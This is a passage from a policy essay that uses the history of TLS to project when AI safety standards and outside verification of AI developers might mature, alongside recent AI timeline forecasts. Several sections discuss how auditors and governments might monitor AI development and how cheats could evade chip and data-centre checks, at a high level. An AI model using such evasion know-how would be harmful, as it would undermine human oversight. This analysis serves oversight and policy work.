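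That would be a major improvement on TLS, where some known weaknesses stayed in the standard for 20 years. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could not be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is still choosing its post-quantum algorithms. He hopes the algorithms that survive will deserve more confidence.

Green also notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that some of the exciting recent results in mathematics came with a proof that a computer can check.

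If AI can produce such proofs for security protocols, it could take over some of the analysis of new TLS extensions, which depends on a few busy specialists. The working group might then be able to require a proof for every extension.

People would still have to decide what to prove, which is most of the problem in AI safety. Green points out that a machine-checked proof is very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that checking the statement often takes a human expert. The TLS 1.3 proofs missed the Selfie attack because of an assumption behind them. An AI system that started from the same assumption would have reached the same incomplete result more quickly.

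### Two years of disagreement over PHP

In October 2026, developers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws were in software, not in a standard, but PHP's maintainers make decisions by consensus, as the IETF does.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of the delay in fixing one of the flaws, which an outside security audit found in 2024. The security team could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking existing software, creating a new weakness or forcing changes on many independent developers. Nobody knew of a way to take over a server with the flaw, and the few people who understood that part of PHP were busy, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026,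 *A structural failure*).

The disagreement ended after researchers used AI tools to examine PHP. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported both flaws, and the foundation made them its top priority. OpenAI and two other security companies found the same flaws in their own audits. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that Calif had developed working attacks, which made the danger hard to dismiss.

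AI therefore helped to speed up agreement in this case, but only indirectly, by supplying the kind of evidence that van der Merwe thought the TLS community was always waiting for. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour by AI models might persuade standards committees in the same way, although committees can more easily dispute what a laboratory test implies about real use.

The repair took another ten weeks. Developers first gave it privately to the largest web hosts, so they could protect their customers before attackers learned the details. But rumours spread two days before the release, Calif accidentally published a video, and the foundation accused another company of releasing the repair early. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that there were attempted attacks from 17 October, four days before the public repair. By 30 October no wave of mass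 break-ins had occurred, which Whittaker attributes partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

Deployment has been slower. The foundation repaired only versions from PHP 8.2 onwards, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a repair. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026), a security vendor's scan from the day before the release, found 4.4 million PHP services on the internet. Of those with a known version, about 79% ran one that the PHP developers no longer supported. Some of these may get repairs from their operating system's maker, and careful operators often hide their version number, so the share without a repair could be lower. Even so, the contrast with Heartbleed is large, since most operators repaired that flaw within a month.

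Whittaker reports that the foundation is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors to fix them. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, known weaknesses can accumulate even as a field's tools improve.

### The December warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

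The US National Security Agency had already urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, jointly asked all organisations to do the same "as soon as possible". British officials confirmed that the discovery existed.

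TLS operators usually waited for a public attack before they acted, but governments and large companies are now asking everyone to upgrade because of an attack that outsiders can't examine. Keeping the attack secret gives defenders time, but it also stops independent researchers from judging how urgent the problem is. Small organisations may wait for proof, as they did with earlier warnings.

The discovery has shortened some timetables. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. That date could slip, since the payment card industry once extended a similar deadline by two years, but each company controls its own systems and has a clear reason to hurry.

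Most other organisations will take longer. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030. The NSA's advice is to start by listing where each system uses the old cryptography and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can update. AI may help with the list, but someone still has to pay for new equipment and install it.

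Better attacks can also delay maturity, because a design counts as mature only while it withstands analysis, and AI has made that analysis harder to withstand. Otto reports that in the same week, Anthropic separately published research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and a related signature standard. The method did not break either one in practice, but it left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST had spent almost eight years choosing and testing these algorithms.

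The news is also relevant to the IETF's dispute over using ML-KEM alone. Doubts about some existing cryptography and slight doubts about its replacement appeared within days of each other, which strengthens the case for hybrids.

### Faster detection without faster enforcement

There is no comparable case yet in which AI has made a safety rule quicker to enforce. An AI system could help a regulator read thousands of pages of developers' risk reports and find contradictions, which would be useful to an office with few specialists. The regulator would still need access to the right records, legal authority to act and time to hear the developer's side.

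Finding violations often takes less time than acting on them. Google found some of Symantec's violations within minutes in 2015, but Chrome did not finish withdrawing trust from the company's old certificates until 2018.

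## What dates does the record suggest for AI safety standards?

Adding the TLS intervals to a start date for AI gives a date between January 2028 and March 2047 for a mature AI safety standard. This range assumes that AI standards will keep pace with TLS, which the calculation can't show.

One possible starting date is September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was the first of the leading developers' safety frameworks and, like SSL 2.0, one company's first attempt.

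| Interval in the TLS record | Length | Added to September 2023 | What AI would have by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of TLS 1.3 to publication | 4 years 4 months | January 2028 | A published standard that researchers analysed thoroughly before release |
| First draft of TLS 1.3 to the June 2022 crawl of popular websites | 8 years 2 months | November 2031 | Such a standard in majority use |
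| SSL 2.0 to TLS 1.3 | 23 years 6 months | March 2047 | A published standard that researchers analysed thoroughly before release |

The November 2031 date is slightly late for majority use, because TLS 1.3 had passed that mark some time before the June 2022 crawl.

January 2028 and March 2047 are estimates for the same event. The first assumes that AI in September 2023 was at the stage web encryption had reached in 2014, and the second assumes it was at the stage web encryption had reached in 1995.

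AI's progress since then is closer to that of SSL after 1995 than to that of TLS 1.3 after its first draft, so January 2028 looks too early. By December 2026, three years and three months had passed since Anthropic published its framework. By July 2017, the same length of time after the first draft of TLS 1.3, the working group had reached draft 21, and several teams had published formal analyses of earlier drafts. AI developers have no shared draft standard that researchers have examined in this way. By May 1998, the same length of time after SSL 2.0, the IETF had taken over the protocol, but TLS 1.0 was still eight months away and most of the damaging attacks were more than a decade away.

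### Other start dates

Other start dates besides September 2023 are defensible. The European Commission had already asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023. For verification, January 2026 may be more suitable, because that is when *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a detailed plan for outside auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information. A pessimist could start in December 2026, arguing that nobody has yet begun the kind of open, heavily analysed design work that produced TLS 1.3.

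| Start | Plus 4 years 4 months | Plus 8 years 2 months | Plus 23 years 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | September 2027 | July 2031 | November 2046 |
| September 2023 | January 2028 | November 2031 | March 2047 |
| January 2026 | May 2030 | March 2034 | July 2049 |
| December 2026 | April 2031 | February 2035 | June 2050 |

Which part of the TLS record AI resembles matters much more to the forecast than the choice of starting point. Using a different interval moves a date by up to 19 years and two months, compared with at most three years and seven months for a different start.

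A few years can still determine whether standards are ready before a particular law's duties apply. If the EU's standards took as long as TLS 1.3, counting from the Commission's request, they would arrive in September 2027, two or three months before the first postponed duties for high-risk AI apply. If they took six years, the average for European standards, they would arrive in May 2029, almost a year and a half after those duties begin.

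None of these dates accounts for the possibility that AI safety standards fail to mature. Some security standards have been slower than TLS, and government evaluation of computer products had not matured after 43 years. Forty-three years from September 2023 would be 2066.

### How much of the first 19 years could AI skip?

The first draft of TLS 1.3 came 19 years and two months after SSL 2.0. The shorter intervals leave out those years of learning from attacks and developing analysis tools.

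AI may not have to repeat all of it. If *s* is the share of those 19 years that AI can skip, the time to a well-analysed standard is roughly:

years = 19.2 × (1 − *s*) + 4.3

| Share skipped | Date, counting from September 2023 |
|---|---|
| All | January 2028 |
| Three-quarters | Late 2032 |
| Half | August 2037 |
| None | March 2047 |

There is some reason to think AI safety standards can skip a good part of the time security protocols took to mature. Without the eight years and nine months when the IETF was not drafting a successor, the full span would suggest a date of June 2038. But that time was not all wasted, because researchers found several important flaws during those years.

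Rules about records may need little preparation, because developers can already borrow auditing methods from other industries and use existing cryptography to protect the records. Rules about how a model behaves may need much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an inspector might confirm that a model scored below a limit on a risk test without knowing whether the limit makes anyone safer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, and that many important properties may stay hard to verify even after engineers have made the testing process secure.

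### Published forecasts for verification

Researchers have published several estimates of when outsiders could check compliance with AI rules. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | How the audit works | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of tests, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Some recent assessments already reach it |
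| 2 | Months of work, relying mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves | $1 million or more | Recommended as a near-term goal for leading developers |
| 3 | Continuous access over several years, covering all the company's activities | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Checks meant to catch deliberate cheating, including by hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

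The dates for the top two levels are much earlier than the TLS record would suggest. Brundage and colleagues call both dates uncertain and make them conditional on significant investment beginning soon after January 2026. They also say that, at the time of writing, level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 was infeasible.

Even if the technology arrives on time, an audit that depends on several years of continuous monitoring cannot provide full assurance in its first months. Level 3 also requires several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body that can inspect their work. One early test of confidential evaluation, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used only small models that were not in commercial use. The early dates are best read as estimates of when a pilot might first work.

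In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues were more cautious about agreements between countries. They judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Governments would need to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a data centre that both sides trust to check sensitive records without revealing them. Five years from publication is July 2030, or December 2031 if the serious effort starts only in December 2026.

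Harack and colleagues already assume three difficulties in this estimate: developers will be able to spread a large training run across many small data centres, algorithms will improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies will want to keep their uses of AI secret. Even after five years, they expect only limited success with AI-enabled weapons, because few governments would let a rival inspect such weapons closely.

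Scher and Thiergart estimate each method separately. The last column below assumes that work began when their report came out in November 2024.

| Method | Estimated time | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Less than 1 year | By November 2025 |
| Inspectors' interviews with developers' staff | Less than 1 year | By November 2025 |
| AI that examines secret data and reports only the result | 1–4 years | November 2025 to November 2028 |
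| Controls on nearly all AI chips | 2–6 years | November 2026 to November 2030 |
| AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety | 3–15 years | November 2027 to November 2039 |

The pattern is plausible because talking to employees needs no new hardware, while a proof of safety needs research that may not succeed. Scher and Thiergart think a national government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions of many methods in months and sturdier ones in a few years. But they give a range of 1 to 100 years, with a question mark, for an agreement that AI models will refuse to help break treaties.

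Baker and colleagues give no overall date. They expect cheats to find ways around checks on chips and data centres until researchers solve a list of open problems. One is how to tell, from the data passing between chips, whether a data centre ran only the job its owner declared.

All these estimates assume that someone does the work. They are also less independent than they look, because Miles Brundage co-wrote three of the four reports. Many of the other contributors are experts who want governments or companies to invest in verification, which may make them optimistic.

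The history of certificates gives the five-year estimate some support. Chrome began requiring all new certificates to be publicly logged five years after engineers published the log design. Five years after the January 2026 auditing plan would be January 2031. But the log design was detailed enough to build from, and Chrome could enforce it alone.

For written standards, the EU's official timetable has been a poor forecast, since the drafters missed both of their deadlines.

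### How fast might AI advance?

Whether these dates are early enough depends on what AI can do by then. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

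Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence came from the outside evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

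This is serious evidence, but METR's estimate covers one company and ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also now expects advanced AI sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

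*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, on the other side of the debate, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

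Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research without a large increase in computing power. Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a great deal once AI does all the research. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the feedback would last long enough to have such a large effect.

### Which standards would arrive in time?

The next table compares these forecasts with the dates counted from September 2023. It uses the end of 2027 for the AI Futures Project and the start of 2030 and 2040 for the other two. The forecasts describe different achievements, so the gaps are only approximate.

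| Forecast | Well-analysed standard, January 2028 | Majority use, November 2031 | Full TLS span, March 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | About the same time | 4 years too late | 19 years too late |
| AI matches the best experts by 2030 (Patel) | 2 years early | 2 years too late | 17 years too late |
| Full automation by 2040 (Erdil's median) | 12 years early | 8 years early | 7 years too late |

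If AI standards need as long as TLS did from its first version, they arrive too late under every one of these forecasts.

If the AI Futures Project is right, about 13 months remain from December 2026, a quarter of the time TLS 1.3 took to design. Even if AI halved that design time, a process starting now would finish in February 2029. A standards body can act quickly on a narrow problem, as the IETF showed when it published its fix for the renegotiation flaw within six months. Developers and governments would therefore do better to focus on measures that are nearly ready, such as whistleblower protection, staff interviews and audits at the second assurance level. These would also need replacing fairly soon, since Scher and Thiergart doubt that the methods they describe would hold up against superintelligent AI.

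Patel's date leaves about three years. A well-analysed standard could exist by 2030 if the field can skip most of the early learning, but most developers might not yet follow it. Legislators could speed up adoption by making the standard compulsory.

Even a design process that began in December 2026 could produce a standard by April 2031, and that standard could reach majority use by February 2035. That would leave almost five years before Erdil's median date to correct mistakes. But a median is a poor deadline for safety work. Erdil also gives a 20% chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, over two years before that standard would be published.

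Forecasts of AI progress can also change faster than standards bodies can respond. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A committee that had planned around the late 2029 date would have lost more than a year of preparation time before finishing a draft.

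Governments could also try to delay powerful AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented mainly as a recommendation, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. That would give standards bodies about 11 years. A standard started in 2029 would reach majority use in 2037 or 2038 if it took as long as TLS 1.3 did, but one that took as long as the full history of TLS would finish more than a decade after 2040.
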